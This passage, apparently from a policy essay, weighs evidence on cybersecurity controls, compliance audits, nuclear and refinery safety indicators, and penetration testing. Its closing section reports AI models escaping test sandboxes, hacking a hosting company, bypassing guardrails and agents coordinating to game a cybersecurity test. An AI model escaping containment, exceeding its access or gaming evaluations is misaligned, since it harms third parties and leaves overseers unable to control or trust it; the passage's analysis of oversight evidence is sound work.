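For hardening, this comes to 10.6. To explain the whole association, a factor such as poor management would have to be 10.6 times as common among firms without hardening and also make a claim 10.6 times as likely. For multi-factor authentication, 2.2 would be enough. Twofold differences between well-run and badly run firms are easy to believe, but tenfold ones are much less so, which suggests that hardening does prevent claims. The true effect is probably smaller than Marsh's figure, though, because the largest of eleven estimates is the one most likely to be inflated by chance.

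A low ranking is weaker evidence than a high one because researchers have mostly studied what they can see from outside a firm. Few have tested internal controls such as encryption and password rules.

### Why multi-factor authentication came last

Multi-factor authentication had the weakest result of Marsh's eleven controls, yet studies of individual accounts found it highly effective. Microsoft researchers found that it cut the risk of compromise by 99 percent for accounts on the company's login service. A study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94 percent of phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted attacks. Both companies had an interest in good results, but the effects are too large to dismiss for that reason.

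Woods and Seymour suggest several explanations. Firms may roll the control out unevenly. Marsh's clients may be large firms with more capable attackers, who can get around weaker versions, for example by hijacking the phone number that receives a login code. Marsh's result may also be spurious, because Marsh did not adjust for other differences between firms.

The two figures could also both be right. Multi-factor authentication stops an attacker who logs in with a stolen password but not one who exploits an unpatched server. If stolen passwords led to 31 percent of claims and the control stopped 99 percent of those, total claims would fall by about 31 percent. That is the drop Marsh's ratio implies, and it could occur even if every firm used the control properly.

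Uneven coverage would still matter a lot. A firm with 1,000 accounts might require a second proof of identity for 950 of them and overlook 50 old or shared ones. An attacker with a list of stolen passwords can try them all and needs only one that works on an overlooked account. Covering 95 percent of accounts may therefore reduce the firm's risk by much less than 95 percent, yet the firm can truthfully tell an auditor that it uses multi-factor authentication.

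Firms can also have backups without getting much benefit from them. In the same ransomware study, firms with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than firms without them. Firms that could recover paid in 65 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the rest, and those that did pay gave up a smaller share of the original demand. Woods and Seymour consider this result somewhat tautological, since a firm that can restore its files has little reason to buy them back. The result is still useful to auditors, who can confirm from a document that backups exist but have to watch a restoration to learn whether they work.

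Woods and Seymour conclude from evidence like this that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion has better support than the second. Marsh's ratio for hardening came from a yes-or-no question, so even a crude question can distinguish safer firms from riskier ones, though it might no longer do so if the law required every firm to answer yes.

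One of the 18 studies, which used a survey of firms in Israel, also gives some support to a short mandatory list. It examined six basic measures: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, endpoint monitoring, encryption and no unsupported software. These measures were associated with a drop from 80 percent to 42 percent in the share of firms reporting an attack in the past year. However, the firms self-reported both their controls and their attacks, and their adoption of the measures was voluntary.

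### Evidence from rules and certificates

Thaw tried to measure the effect of the rules themselves, using 2,107 reports of breaches at US organizations from 2000 to 2010, taken from a database that volunteers helped compile. Of these, 810 involved banks, hospitals and other organizations in finance and health care, which were already subject to management-based rules when state breach notification laws began to spread. The other 1,297 involved organizations in industries that mostly had no security rules before then.

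Reports from both groups began rising around summer 2004, as organizations learned of their duty to notify people, and began falling around summer 2008. Thaw fitted a straight line to each decline. The slope was −0.150 for finance and health care and −0.588 for the other industries, where reports fell almost four times as fast. He concludes that management-based rules combined with notification laws may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone.

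This seems backwards, since the group with the extra rules improved more slowly. Thaw argues that banks and hospitals already had better security and so had less room to improve. That may be true, but we would see the same slow decline if the earlier rules had achieved nothing and these organizations were slow to respond to the new ones. The decline in finance and health care was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

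The fourfold ratio is also partly due to the groups starting with different numbers of reports. If Thaw's time variable counts months from January 2000, as seems likely from his figures, reports fell from about 27 to 10 a month in the previously unregulated industries and from about 14 to 10 in finance and health care. Those are falls of 63 and 28 percent, a ratio of a little over two.

Thaw acknowledges that the ratio depends on when he dates the start of the decline, though finance and health care always had the shallower slope. He also notes that nobody knows how many breaches the database missed. Some of the decline may have come from encryption, because a firm that lost an encrypted laptop did not have to report it. His data are consistent with management-based rules working, but they are weak evidence for it.

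Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme allows a more direct test because it certifies only five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 article by Anne W on the National Cyber Security Centre's website, reports that government analysts had studied attacks on several large organizations and judged that one or more of these controls would have stopped them. Firms assess themselves for the basic certificate and an outside body reviews their answers, while the "Plus" version adds independent testing. Some government contracts have required a certificate since 2014, but The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organizations had one in early 2024.

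Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W gives a figure of 92 percent, from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

The free insurance makes it hard to tell whether certification caused those differences. Certified British organizations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cover free, whereas uncertified ones presumably had to buy the policy. People who buy insurance often expect to need it, and some who get it free may forget they have it. Either tendency would make certified firms claim less often than uncertified ones, even if they were no more secure. The data also cover few large firms, because most exceed the turnover limit.

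The shortage of outcome data that helped keep process rules in place also makes it hard to find out whether they work. Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation relied on surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never had a certificate. It did not try to count attacks, because they may be infrequent and victims may not disclose them. Among the holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organizations without certificates were similarly confident in their own grasp of security, which Pye Tait attributed to overconfidence. Of 315 respondents asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, 8 percent said yes, 35 percent said no and 57 percent could not tell.

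In a more encouraging case from the NCSC, one of Britain's largest wealth management companies asked its network of more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain the Plus certificate, and security incidents fell by around 80 percent. Because the company asked the whole network, the result depends less on careful firms choosing to join. But this is a before-and-after comparison of one network, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the fall.

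The evaluation also repeats a claim that the five controls protect against up to 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. The claim comes from a desk exercise in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, who randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software and hardware flaws published over two years and checked which applied to four small and medium-sized firms, including a web developer and a hotel business. At least one firm was exposed to 137 of the flaws. The controls would have fully dealt with 95 of these, partly dealt with 40 and done nothing about two.

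Patching contributed the most, as expected, since Such and colleagues assumed that firms would install every patch promptly and correctly. For 38 of the 40 partial successes, protection depended on the supplier releasing a patch. Woods and Seymour add that attackers exploit only about 5 percent of flaws and do not pick them at random. The exercise also left out phishing and insider attacks. It is good evidence that the five controls address the right kind of flaw, but it provides very little evidence of how often certified firms suffer breaches.

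Some certified organizations have suffered well-known breaches. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis, examined every question about the five controls and every test for the Plus certificate, and concluded that neither certificate could serve as independent assurance. It also found problems with applying the scheme to large organizations, for which the insurance figures are least informative.

### How firms pass audits and remain insecure

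Auditors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, two months before it suffered a large data breach. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) cites the case as evidence that fully compliant organizations can still be breached. The case can't show that the standard is ineffective, because even a standard that prevented 90 percent of breaches would leave some certified firms among the victims.

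One reason is that the standards have flaws. Stevens and colleagues read three US standards line by line, looking for weaknesses that would remain even with full compliance. The standards cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They found 148 problems, including vague requirements, outdated technology and poorly defined deadlines. Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, considered ten plausible and rejected three.

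The researchers favored the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the confirmation rate may not apply to the rest. A confirmed weakness also may not have led to a breach. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organizations that add their own measures to fix weaknesses that a standard does not cover. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, and an organization that did only what these auditors checked would keep the weaknesses that the standard does not cover.

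An organization can also install what a standard requires and get little from it. Angst, Block and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). Contrary to their expectation, more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches across the whole sample. They then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. Security investments reduced breaches in only one group, and the benefit took time to appear.

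Angst and colleagues call the hospitals that benefited "substantive" adopters, meaning they made the technology part of their daily work. The others were "symbolic" adopters, which tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based or not affiliated with a university. The paper gives the example of a wireless network with weak, outdated encryption. Such a network would pass an audit that checked only whether it was encrypted.

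The researchers did not observe whether a hospital's adoption was symbolic. They inferred it partly from the pattern of breaches and then used it to explain those breaches, which is somewhat circular. The hospitals' characteristics fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that large university hospitals can afford better security staff. Some security tools also help hospitals notice breaches, which could hide a real benefit in the full sample. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that buying more security products reliably reduces reported breaches.

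Compliance also takes up time that staff could spend on security. In 2023, finance industry representatives told the White House that security chiefs and other senior cyber leaders were spending 30 percent to more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance (Healey 2026, *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*). One organization that worked with Stevens and colleagues had 10 percent of its entire workforce on compliance alone.

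The finance figure comes from an industry that would like a lighter burden, and some of the time it includes probably goes to work that firms would do anyway. It is still plausible, given how detailed the rules can be. Healey's examples include a US electricity standard that requires companies to record everyone who enters a server room and keep the log for 90 days. Nothing in Woods and Seymour's review suggests that such logs prevent breaches.

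### Controls that have earned a place in a rule

Expert opinion does not narrow the list of controls much. For *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (2021), Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 standard controls, and a majority considered every one of them effective. Each practitioner could also name up to three as the most effective, and no control got more than seven votes. Two controls got seven, including vulnerability assessment, which the practitioners thought firms rarely carried out.

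Lists based on evidence also disagree. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's cybersecurity research center (CACR), scored safeguards by how many of three systematic studies supported them and put twelve in its top group. Three of the twelve are forms of multi-factor authentication, which came last in Marsh's data. The top group does not include ordinary software patching, which Woods and Seymour rank second.

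Secure configuration and limits on administrator accounts do well on both the CACR list and Marsh's figures, so they have the strongest case for being required. Patching also belongs in a rule if the rule concentrates on flaws that attackers are exploiting, because a deadline for every flaw would waste effort on the 95 percent that nobody exploits. The ban on unsupported software in the Israeli study is easy to check, and Coalition's claims data support it. Multi-factor authentication is worth requiring for remote access and administrator accounts despite its low rank, because it works so well against stolen passwords. Tested backups limit the damage from an attack but do not prevent one.

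Woods and Seymour would not mandate any of these. They prefer public services that help firms do the work, such as the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. But their evidence is a better argument against requiring particular products, or accepting a bare "yes", than against requiring a few basic controls and measuring how well firms carry them out:

| Control | What a yes-or-no audit establishes | What an auditor could measure |
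|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration | The firm has a standard for it | Unneeded services that outsiders can reach |
| Administrator accounts | The firm has an access policy | How many people have such access and how many need it |
| Patching | The firm has a patching process | Days taken to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| Multi-factor authentication | The firm uses it | Share of remote and administrator accounts covered, and by which method |
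| Backups | The firm makes them | Hours needed to restore critical systems in a test |

Some of these measurements take little effort, such as counting the accounts with privileged access. All of these measurements are also harder for a firm to satisfy with a document, though it could still improve its results just before the audit. Stevens and colleagues report that many organizations do their compliance work shortly before an audit and then neglect security until the next one. Healey recommends continuous testing for firms that can manage it, and discloses that he advises a company that sells it.

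Even a thorough audit of controls can overlook which products a firm uses. Coalition's policyholders with exposed devices from Fortinet, which makes equipment for virtual private networks (encrypted connections for remote staff), were three times as likely as others to file a claim. An auditor who checked only whether those firms had a virtual private network would have counted it in their favor.

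## Indicators that warn before a rare disaster

Insurers can test whether slow patching predicts ordinary breaches because they have thousands of claims to compare it with, but catastrophes are too rare to test this way. Regulators of nuclear plants, refineries and airlines faced this problem long before cyber regulators did, and they responded by measuring events that fall short of disaster.

A trustworthy indicator has to predict the harm, preferably by measuring a step that leads to it. It has to be hard to improve without also lowering the risk, or firms will improve the number instead of safety. It also has to vary between firms or over time, since nobody can learn much from a test that everyone passes. Few indicators do well on all three. Near misses are strong evidence of danger and hard to fake, but they are rare. Overdue inspections are common enough to count, but a manager can clear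 the backlog with hasty inspections and leave the plant as dangerous as before.

### Scoring faults at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The program calculates how close an actual fault brought a plant to damaging its reactor core.

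NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and discard about 85 percent of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and can often rule a fault out with a rough calculation. Otherwise, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, marking the broken equipment as failed and adjusting for anything else unusual at the time. The model combines the failure probabilities of the remaining equipment and operators into a probability of core damage. A second analyst checks the work, and if the fault is serious enough to count as a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment.

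A fault counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. If the result is at least one in 1,000, the fault is a significant precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress. The precursor threshold for shutdowns can be higher at some plants. A transformer fire that shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 did not count as a precursor because its result was six in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

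Suppose a cooling pipe breaks at a nuclear plant, and any one of three safety systems can prevent core damage. If each system fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one system was already broken, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Often a system is broken for a while but no pipe breaks. The analyst then also has to multiply by the probability that a pipe would break during that time. If pipes break once a century and the system was broken for three months, that probability is 0.25 percent. The fault therefore added about one in 4 million to the risk of core damage, too little to count as a precursor.

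These multiplications assume that the systems fail independently. Suppose instead that one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three systems, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake on each. Shared causes alone would then disable all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

| State of the three safety systems when the pipe breaks | Probability that none of them works |
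|---|---|
| All in service, failures independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One already broken, failures independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| All in service, one failure in ten shared by all three | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, each system still fails exactly 1 percent of the time, so testing the systems separately would not reveal the thousandfold increase in risk. The NRC's models include failures with a shared cause, but engineers have far less data on those failures than on the failure of a single pump.

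The method resembles the annual loss expectancy that US agencies gave up in 1996, which also multiplied estimates together. The NRC has better inputs, because pumps and generators fail often enough to have measurable failure rates. Its final estimates are still hard to check, because there have been no further meltdowns to compare them with.

In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 needed closer analysis, and the NRC identified ten precursors, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Ten is enough to study, and six of them involved emergency diesel generators, which suggests where to look for trouble. But the risk is heavy-tailed even among precursors. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so their average risk was nearly 70 times that of the other 72.

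The NRC found no rising trend over the decade and took this as evidence that its oversight was working. That evidence is fairly weak because two events accounted for so much of the risk, and one more event of the same size would have raised the ten-year total by about a third. The program is also better at measuring risk across the industry than at judging a single plant. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes the program's main purpose as estimating the combined risk from all operating reactors.

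### The green ratings at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the lid down to its stainless steel lining. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) notes that the lining was less than a third of an inch thick, was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge.

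If the lining had burst, the plant would have relied on emergency pumps to keep the core covered, first with stored water and then with water collected from the bottom of the building. Later in 2002, the owner discovered that debris could have blocked the intake for the collected water and damaged the high-pressure pumps. NRC (2004) modeled all these faults together and estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before the discovery. Varying the main assumptions one at a time gave results from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. At the end of 2024, Davis-Besse was still the most recent significant precursor.

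NRC inspectors had rated the same faults separately, as they normally do. They gave the lid the worst of four ratings, the debris the second worst and the pumps the third worst. The combined analysis gave a much higher risk than the separate ratings because the pumps and the water intake would have had to protect the core if the lid had failed.

However, the program could calculate all this only after someone had found the cavity. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. From April 2000 until the discovery, the plant received only green ratings, the best available, under an NRC system that combines inspection results with indicators reported by the plant.

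One of those indicators was leakage of cooling water. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. GAO found that leakage at Davis-Besse had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999, it settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times the old level. The NRC did not pursue this informative change because the rate was still well below its generous limit. The owner later estimated that the tube beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute.

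Another sign was the boric acid that collected on the building's air coolers. Workers had to clean it off 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before, and the owner made this a routine maintenance job. Because the NRC considered the owner a good performer, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it harder to discover that the good ratings were wrong.

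That history makes the latest ratings less reassuring than they look. Davies (2026) reported in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025* that five reactors were in the second of five categories and the other 90 were in the top one. The plants may well be very safe, but the categories now do little to distinguish them. In March 2026 the NRC approved cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38 percent and for security inspections by 50 percent, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). NRC (2026) cited the industry's sustained performance as one reason for the cuts.

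Fewer inspections could also improve the indicators without improving safety. Inspectors issued findings on eight of the ten precursors in 2024, and the plant had filed no report on one of them. If the count falls over the next few years, the NRC will have to work out whether there were fewer faults or its inspectors found fewer.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum, shot out of the drum's stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

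BP's injury rates had been improving. At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine its US refineries. The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and cuts) from process safety (keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment). It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as quoted by Izundu in the Oil & Gas Journal.

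An injury rate measures a real outcome and varies enough to track from year to year. BP mistakenly used it to predict major accidents, a different kind of harm. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but do not stop a tower from overfilling, so a refinery's injury rate can improve for years while its alarms and relief systems deteriorate.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, made a similar mistake by aiming its inspections at sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite several fatal accidents there since 1985, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

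Waiting for explosions would not have worked either. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned that a period without a process accident does not necessarily mean all is well and can breed complacency.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended a common set of process safety indicators, and in April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published them as standard 754. The standard sorts indicators into four tiers:

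| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A release that kills someone or causes a large fire | Public reporting and comparison |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A smaller release of a flammable liquid | Public reporting and comparison |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A pressure relief valve opens, or a tower exceeds its safe level | Inside the company |
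| 4 | How well the site runs its safety program | Share of safety inspections completed on time | Inside the company |

Tier 1 events are hard to hide and clearly matter, but a single refinery may have none for years. Tier 3 events are more frequent and can still lead to an explosion. If a site normally has 40 a year, chance will typically move the count by about six up or down, so a fall to 20 probably means something has changed. But the change may be in how carefully staff record the events, and a plant manager under pressure to cut Tier 3 events could raise the level at which an alarm is counted as a Tier 3 event.

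Tier 4 indicators have the most data and the weakest link to harm. They resemble process controls, except that they measure how completely a site carries out a task instead of recording that a procedure exists. A site could score well on timely inspections even if its inspectors miss most problems. Tier 4 indicators deserve more trust if sites that score well on them later have fewer events in the higher tiers.

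The standard did not cover offshore drilling. In the month it was published, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused someone to miss a day of work. BP was again relying on a good injury record, five years after Texas City. The Chemical Safety Board found that the offshore industry's measures still focused on personal safety and on infrequent lagging indicators (reported in Insurance Journal, 2012).

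### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

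In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national program for reporting such near misses. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

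Because confidentiality alone would give pilots little reason to file a report, the FAA also agrees not to fine them or suspend their licenses for a violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the pilot's first in five years. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, so if the FAA punished everyone who reported, it would mostly hear about mistakes that somebody else had noticed.

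A pilot who reports a violation can be better off than one who keeps quiet. CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, offers firms less in return, since it only keeps a report from making their legal position worse. The NRC moved a little toward the pilots' arrangement in early 2026, when it stopped counting certain lower-risk faults against a nuclear plant's overall rating if the plant finds them itself. The change is meant to encourage plants to look for faults.

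The reports pilots file with NASA are as poor a basis for statistics as breach reports, because their number depends on how many pilots choose to file. Their value is in describing hazards that nobody knew to count, such as a misleading approach chart.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

A cyber regulator can look for warning signs without asking firms to disclose anything. In the 2015 study *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Yang Liu and colleagues tried to forecast which organizations would suffer a breach, using 258 measurements of each organization's network, all collected from outside. Some measured poor management, such as misconfigured servers. Others tracked malicious traffic from the network, such as spam, which can mean that criminals already control some of its computers.

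Liu and colleagues trained a statistical model on organizations with and without a publicly reported incident, using measurements from before the incidents. They then tested it on organizations that were not in the training data. The model flagged about 90 percent of the victims and about 10 percent of the others.

The chance that a flagged firm will be breached depends on how common breaches are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 firms will have a breach next year, and a model flags 18 of those 20 along with 98 of the 980 firms that won't have one. A regulator might conclude from the model's 90 percent detection rate that a flagged firm has a 90 percent chance of a breach, but only 18 of the 116 flagged firms, or about 16 percent, will be breached. If the breach rate were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, a model with the same error rates would bring that figure below 2 percent.

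Fining a firm on that basis would be unfair, since more than four out of five flagged firms would have had no breach. The forecast is much better for deciding where to send inspectors. A regulator that visited the 116 flagged firms out of 1,000 would reach 18 of the 20 future victims. A flagged firm is nearly 70 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged firm, whose chance is about 0.2 percent.

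The real advantage would probably be smaller. The model was trained on public reports, so it may partly predict which firms get into the news, and some firms labeled as non-victims may have had breaches that nobody noticed.

Later studies used insurance claims, which avoids part of that problem. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study in which the overall score from BitSight, a company that scans networks from outside, was the strongest predictor of claims between late 2018 and mid-2021, ahead of patching speed. In another study, by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the strongest predictor was the firm's revenue. Firm size helps an insurer set a price, but a regulator judging security would have to adjust for it, as with the hosting providers.

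Scan scores may also stop predicting incidents once firms have a reason to improve them. In the review, one measure linked to fewer incidents is hiding which version of a program a server runs. This can deter attackers who search for outdated versions, but it doesn't fix any flaws in the program. A firm could raise its score this way, and a determined attacker could still try to exploit a flaw. Scans also miss everything behind the firm's outer defenses, including whether it could restore its files.

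### Attacks and outages on purpose

A regulator can make up for the shortage of real attacks by arranging test attacks. The Pentagon did this on a large scale in the 1990s. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected banks, insurers and other important financial firms to undergo a more elaborate version, called a *threat-led penetration test*, at least every three years.

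The test begins with research into who is likely to attack the firm and how. Hired testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security staff have to detect the attack and respond as they would to a real one. Afterwards the testers and security staff review the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix what went wrong.

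Such a test is much harder to pass with paperwork than an audit is. Whether the testers got in is not very informative, because a skilled team with three months usually gets in. The time until staff noticed, or the number of critical systems the testers reached, would vary more. But these results are hard to compare between firms, since one may have faced better testers than another, and one test every three years provides very few data points.

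DORA does not set a passing score for the test. The authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly, and it can follow up on the repair plan. The legal requirement is therefore still a process rule, even though the test measures how well the defenses work. Leaving out a passing score is defensible because a firm that needed to pass would have a reason to hire weak testers or steer them away from its worst systems. DORA limits that temptation by letting authorities approve the scope and by requiring the largest banks to use outside testers.

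US nuclear plants have a physical equivalent, in which a mock adversary force attacks the site and the guards try to stop it. Federal law requires these exercises at least every three years. Until now the NRC has run them with its own mock attackers, but after the current three-year cycle it will observe exercises that plants run themselves. Plants can already choose to write the detailed scenario themselves, using targets and attack routes the NRC selects. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC will also describe results to emphasize overall readiness and learning. These changes may save money, but a plant that organizes the attack on its own guards has less reason to make it difficult, so the results will be weaker evidence.

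Some technology companies go further and break their own systems every day. Netflix has spent about 15 years developing *chaos engineering*, which means switching off parts of its network at random, from single servers to whole regions, to make sure the service keeps running. Healey proposes that regulators accept this as evidence, so that a firm that has to show it can recover from an outage could point to ten it had handled that day without disruption.

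This is an unusually good indicator for accidental failures. It measures recovery directly, it produces a lot of data, and the easiest way to get good results is to build a system that recovers. Healey acknowledges that most firms can't do it yet and suggests starting with cloud providers, which could then offer it to their customers. A hospital, for example, would be reckless to switch off parts of its network at random before it knew that its backups worked.

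Surviving random outages is weaker evidence that a firm would survive a deliberate attack. If servers fail independently, a firm with three copies of its data will rarely lose all of them. A ransomware gang looks for all three before it locks any, and with an administrator's stolen password it may be able to delete the backups too. The attacker is like the shared cause in the nuclear example, which disables every safety system at once. A firm could test for this by rehearsing recovery as if an intruder had all of an administrator's passwords.

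### When the hazard adapts

The precursor program does not evaluate security-related reports from nuclear plants, and its arithmetic would be hard to apply to them. A pump that fails in 1 percent of tests will probably fail about as often next year, but a lock that stops 99 percent of burglars will stop far fewer once they learn how to open it. Multiplying rates like the lock's would give a precise answer that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

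Part of the method can still work. An analyst who cannot estimate how often attackers will get into a network can assume that one has and ask what would stop them next. The NRC's mock attacks likewise assume an attack of a specified strength. A bank could give testers an ordinary employee's password and measure how far they get before someone notices. This test requires no forecast of how many passwords criminals will steal, but its result depends on whether the testers are as good as the criminals, so the bank would need to repeat it as attack methods change.

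Publicity is also riskier when an adversary can adapt. Warning every airline about the hill near Dulles could only help, but publishing a list of weaknesses in a bank's defenses would also help its attackers. In 2004 the NRC released a summary of the Davis-Besse risk analysis but withheld the details, because its rules after the September 11 attacks restricted information that could help someone plan an assault on a plant. Regulators can share detailed results among themselves and publish only totals, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the indicators are any good.

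Forecasts from scans need checking most often because they depend on attackers continuing to exploit the same visible weaknesses. If criminals move from unpatched servers to bribing employees, a model trained on last year's breaches will still give good scores to firms with well-patched servers. A regulator would have to compare the scores with new incidents every year or so and drop those that no longer predict breaches, which again requires firms to report their breaches. Recovery time should remain a useful indicator for longer, since a bank that can rebuild its systems from clean copies within two hours is better off however the attackers got in.

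## Whether AI safety faces the same pull toward checklists

In late July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that hundreds of agents (copies of a model that act without step-by-step instructions) coordinated on a message board to score better on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's AI safety law, and the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to announce it.

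AI regulators therefore have gaps in their records much like those in cybersecurity, some of them worse. But they could also get kinds of evidence that no breach investigator has ever had.

### Where the evidence is worse than in cybersecurity

When a model misbehaves in an internal test, often only the developer knows, whereas a bank's insurer, its outside investigators and sometimes its customers find out when criminals break into the bank. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites. Many of these incidents had not become public, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

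That is the closest thing to a count of dangerous behavior by frontier models (the most capable ones), but a poor one. It comes from unnamed sources and mixes failed attempts with successful ones, and real events with tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It also depends on how much testing the companies do. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs of a task it could not solve any other way. With the same model, a developer that ran this test 10,000 times would record about 150 attempts, and one that ran it a million times would record about 15,000. Ranking developers by incidents would penalize those that test more, just as ranking the US armed services by reported attacks would have penalized the Air Force for being better at detecting them.

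Harm from AI is about as hard to attribute as harm from data breaches, though for a different reason. GAO's identity theft investigators often couldn't tell which breach a thief's information had come from. If someone makes a poison after consulting a chatbot, two textbooks and a friend, investigators may recover the whole conversation and still not know whether the chatbot made a difference. The same is true when a person in distress talks to a chatbot for weeks and then commits suicide.

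AI safety differs most from cybersecurity in its data on the worst events. Cybersecurity has few catastrophes, but Scott could list 25 incidents that each cost $800 million or more. The failures that most worry AI safety researchers, such as permanently losing control of a capable model or a model helping someone start a pandemic, have never happened, so regulators have no losses from which to estimate how likely or severe they would be. Regulators also cannot assume that small incidents predict large ones, since BP's injury rates did not predict the explosion at Texas City.

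A complete record of outcomes would not solve this problem. The acceptable number of such disasters is zero, and a legislature could write that limit into law, but regulators could enforce it only after a disaster had happened. To prevent one, they have to require precautions beforehand. This argument for process rules is much weaker for ordinary breaches, because a society can survive them, count them and learn from them.

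Like banks, AI developers have to worry about outsiders who look for ways around their defenses, but their own models may do so too. AI executives told Mills that when a model gets past a guardrail, it often uses a technique that may never have occurred to a human. The arithmetic that works for nuclear pumps is therefore as unreliable for AI as it is for locks.

Finally, the technology changes faster in AI. In the earlier example, a study with a hundred firms in each group would need 23 years to confirm that a security safeguard halves a 2 percent annual risk, which is already unrealistically long. AI developers now replace their leading models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next.

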